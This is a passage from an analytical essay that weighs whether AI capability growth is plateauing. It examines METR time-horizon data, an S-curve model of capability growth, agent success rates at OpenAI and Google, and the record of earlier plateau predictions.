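Researchers built the index and the time horizon because models so often hit the ceiling of individual benchmarks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that models master a typical benchmark so soon after its release that nobody can draw a long-term trend from it. But these broader measures also depend on their hardest tasks. METR had too few of those left for Claude Opus 4.6, which produced a very wide interval instead of a flat line.

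### Two S-curves that look like one exponential

The most explicit statistical case for a coming plateau uses METR's own data. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, propose that the steady growth in time horizons came from two separate technologies. Ordinary training improved first and then levelled off, after which reasoning took over. Their model is

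h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

with b(d) = σ(δ₁d + δ₂) and r(d) = σ(θ₁d + θ₂). As before, h is the time horizon, and d is the model's release date. The S-curve b describes the base model and r describes reasoning, with r set to zero for models that do not reason. The other letters are fitted constants.

The two parts multiply because reasoning adds more to a stronger base model. This multiplication allows a series of S-curves to look exponential. In a simplified version with two equally steep curves, the product grows about 7.4-fold per unit of time while both are in their early, rapid phase. It grows about 2.7-fold when only the second is still in that phase, and then hardly at all. Ge and colleagues prove a general version for any number of evenly spaced curves. Progress ends when the last curve levels off, unless someone invents another.

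They fitted this model to the 15 most capable models in METR's data, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and compared it with several alternatives:

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| A single S-curve | 27 |
| Two S-curves multiplied | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two flexible curves (splines) multiplied | 512 |
| Two exponentials multiplied | 2,875 |

The comparison is less favourable to the S-curves than it appears, as Ge and colleagues partly acknowledge. They tested every curve on the data used to fit it, which favours the S-curves because they have more adjustable constants than METR's exponential. Their error measure also squares each miss in minutes, which gives the newest AI models most of the weight. A 2-minute miss on a 4-minute horizon adds 4 to the total, while a 20-minute miss on a 160-minute horizon adds 400, although the first is far larger in proportion. METR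 fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, so that errors were measured in proportion, and the fit explains 98% of the variation in that logarithm.

METR rejects S-curves for a different reason. The early part of an S-curve is almost identical to an exponential, so small changes in the data can change the estimated ceiling enormously. METR had seen no sign of growth slowing, so it had no basis for estimating the ceiling.

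Later data can test the single S-curve. An S-curve reaches half of its ceiling at its inflection point, which this one puts at 6 June 2025. GPT-5 came out two months later with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the curve's ceiling cannot be much higher than four and a half hours, or six hours on METR's revised scale. Eleven days after the date on the paper, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That estimate was not decisive because its interval started at 5 hours, below the six-hour ceiling, but a horizon of a full working week in November would be.

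The model with two curves held up for longer. It puts the inflection point for base models at 21 November 2024 and for reasoning at 6 June 2026, and its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. At one doubling every seven months from GPT-5, that exponential reaches about 7 hours in July. Both S-curves are past their midpoints by then, so neither factor can double again. Task length could therefore still grow less than fourfold, to at most about 28 hours, which is short of a working week of about 40 hours. METR's original exponential also did badly, since it would have given only about 10 hours by November.

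Neither comparison is conclusive, because the tasks changed and the figures are second-hand. Ge and colleagues never claimed that their forecast was reliable. They wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible. A defender of their model could add a third S-curve for whatever has driven progress since mid-2026, such as AI assistance in research. This would be legitimate, since the model predicts a plateau only in the absence of breakthroughs. For the same reason, the model cannot predict when growth will stop, which depends on whether another curve is about to begin, and past data do not show that.

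### Work inside AI companies

Naam challenges the trend on different grounds, arguing that benchmark tasks have little to do with real work. OpenAI and Google have published how often their AI agents succeed at tasks that employees give them. Naam calculates from these data that agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of up to about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes a correction for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on the Capabilities Index and METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long. The task length projected in the scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is too high by a factor of more than 100. Naam also finds that the task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either forecast implied, so the gap is widening.

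OpenAI's own summary of the same period sounds more like rapid progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the success rate of its agents doubled on tasks of two to four hours between March and October, and nearly tripled on tasks of four to eight hours. METR's formula can turn these rates into time horizons if one takes 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths in the two groups:

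| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks. The 80% horizon grew by less than a third in seven months. These estimates are rough, since they use only two points per date and the 80% values lie well outside the range of the data. But they suggest that Naam and OpenAI can both be right. Agents now complete many more of the long tasks, while their failures on short ones have declined much less.

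One possible reason is that some failures are unrelated to task length. If 15% of requests fail because the request is unclear or a tool breaks, no model can succeed more than 85% of the time even on the shortest tasks, and the 80% horizon will stay short while the 50% horizon grows. Naam tried to correct for this, and his conclusions changed little. Success also depends on the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25% of those to write code for running models.

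The apparent growth may also overstate or understate the model's progress, because employees choose which tasks to delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from these choices. If researchers learned to keep unsuitable tasks for themselves, success rates would rise even if the model had not changed, whereas if they began delegating harder tasks, the rates would understate its progress.

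METR does not seem to have answered Naam directly, but it accepts much of his case about the level. Its testers know as little about a project as a new employee would, so they take longer than an expert who works on it every day. Naam cites an estimate that they can take up to ten times as long. A full tenfold correction would shrink the gap at OpenAI from 33-fold to about threefold, or less than two doublings. METR also says that its tasks are cleaner than ordinary work and that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when the scoring is automatic. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the tasks involve no other people or agents, seldom require careful use of a limited resource and rarely punish mistakes. He also objects that METR drew its human times from a small and unrepresentative group.

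These objections all concern how long the tasks really are. If horizons on benchmarks and in the workplace differ by a constant factor, the growth rate is the same for both, and METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields with very different horizons. Only Naam's claim that the factor is growing is relevant to the plateau argument, and it rests on a few months of data from one company at one level of reliability.

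Progress on work that no program can check is even less certain. In tests reported in its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the results did not surprise him. Reinforcement learning helps most where success is easy to verify, so abilities that depend on judgement could well improve more slowly. However, one round of results cannot establish a rate of improvement, and FrontierMath scores were also once close to zero.

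Stanford's 2026 AI Index said that capability "is not plateauing" but accelerating, based largely on benchmarks of the kind Naam distrusts. His data weaken the claim that capability is accelerating. They don't show a plateau, since agents at OpenAI improved at every task length for which the company gave figures.

### The record of earlier predictions

Predictions of a plateau have a poor record, although some were right about the inputs. In 2020, Thompson and colleagues warned that progress through computing power would soon become too expensive. The cost rose steeply, but developers paid it. In 2022, CSET researchers correctly expected training compute to fall below its earlier trend. The same year, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira, critics described deep learning as reaching diminishing returns. At the time, GPT-3.5 could complete tasks of about 30 seconds. Four years later, METR's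 central estimate for the best model was 12 hours, an increase of more than ten doublings.

In late 2024, Alexandr Wang spoke of a "wall" and Ilya Sutskever of "peak data". The time horizon then rose from 40 minutes to about 12 hours in fourteen months, largely because developers had started to train models to reason. Neither man had ruled this out, but some people wrongly took their remarks to mean that AI as a whole was about to stall.

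The next prediction of a plateau could be right even if all the earlier ones were wrong. Suppose rapid growth has a 15% chance of ending for good in any given year. It would still have a 38% chance of lasting six years. If it did, everyone who had predicted a plateau in those years would have been wrong, but the chance of growth ending in the seventh year would still be 15%. If progress consists of successive S-curves, every prediction of a final plateau except the last must be wrong. Gusev and Bernal Neira expect the trend to continue, but concede for this reason that they cannot rule out a plateau.

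The record of failed predictions counts against inferring a limit on AI from a limit on one input. Each time, developers found more money, a better method or a new source of training signal, so a new prediction that rests on the same inference deserves the same doubt. The full plateau argument is meant to avoid this mistake by including, as its third and fourth premises, the claim that no substitute will be good enough. Past failures cannot settle whether those premises will hold, but at the pace of late 2026, the lack of a substitute for scaling would begin to show in the time horizon within a few months.
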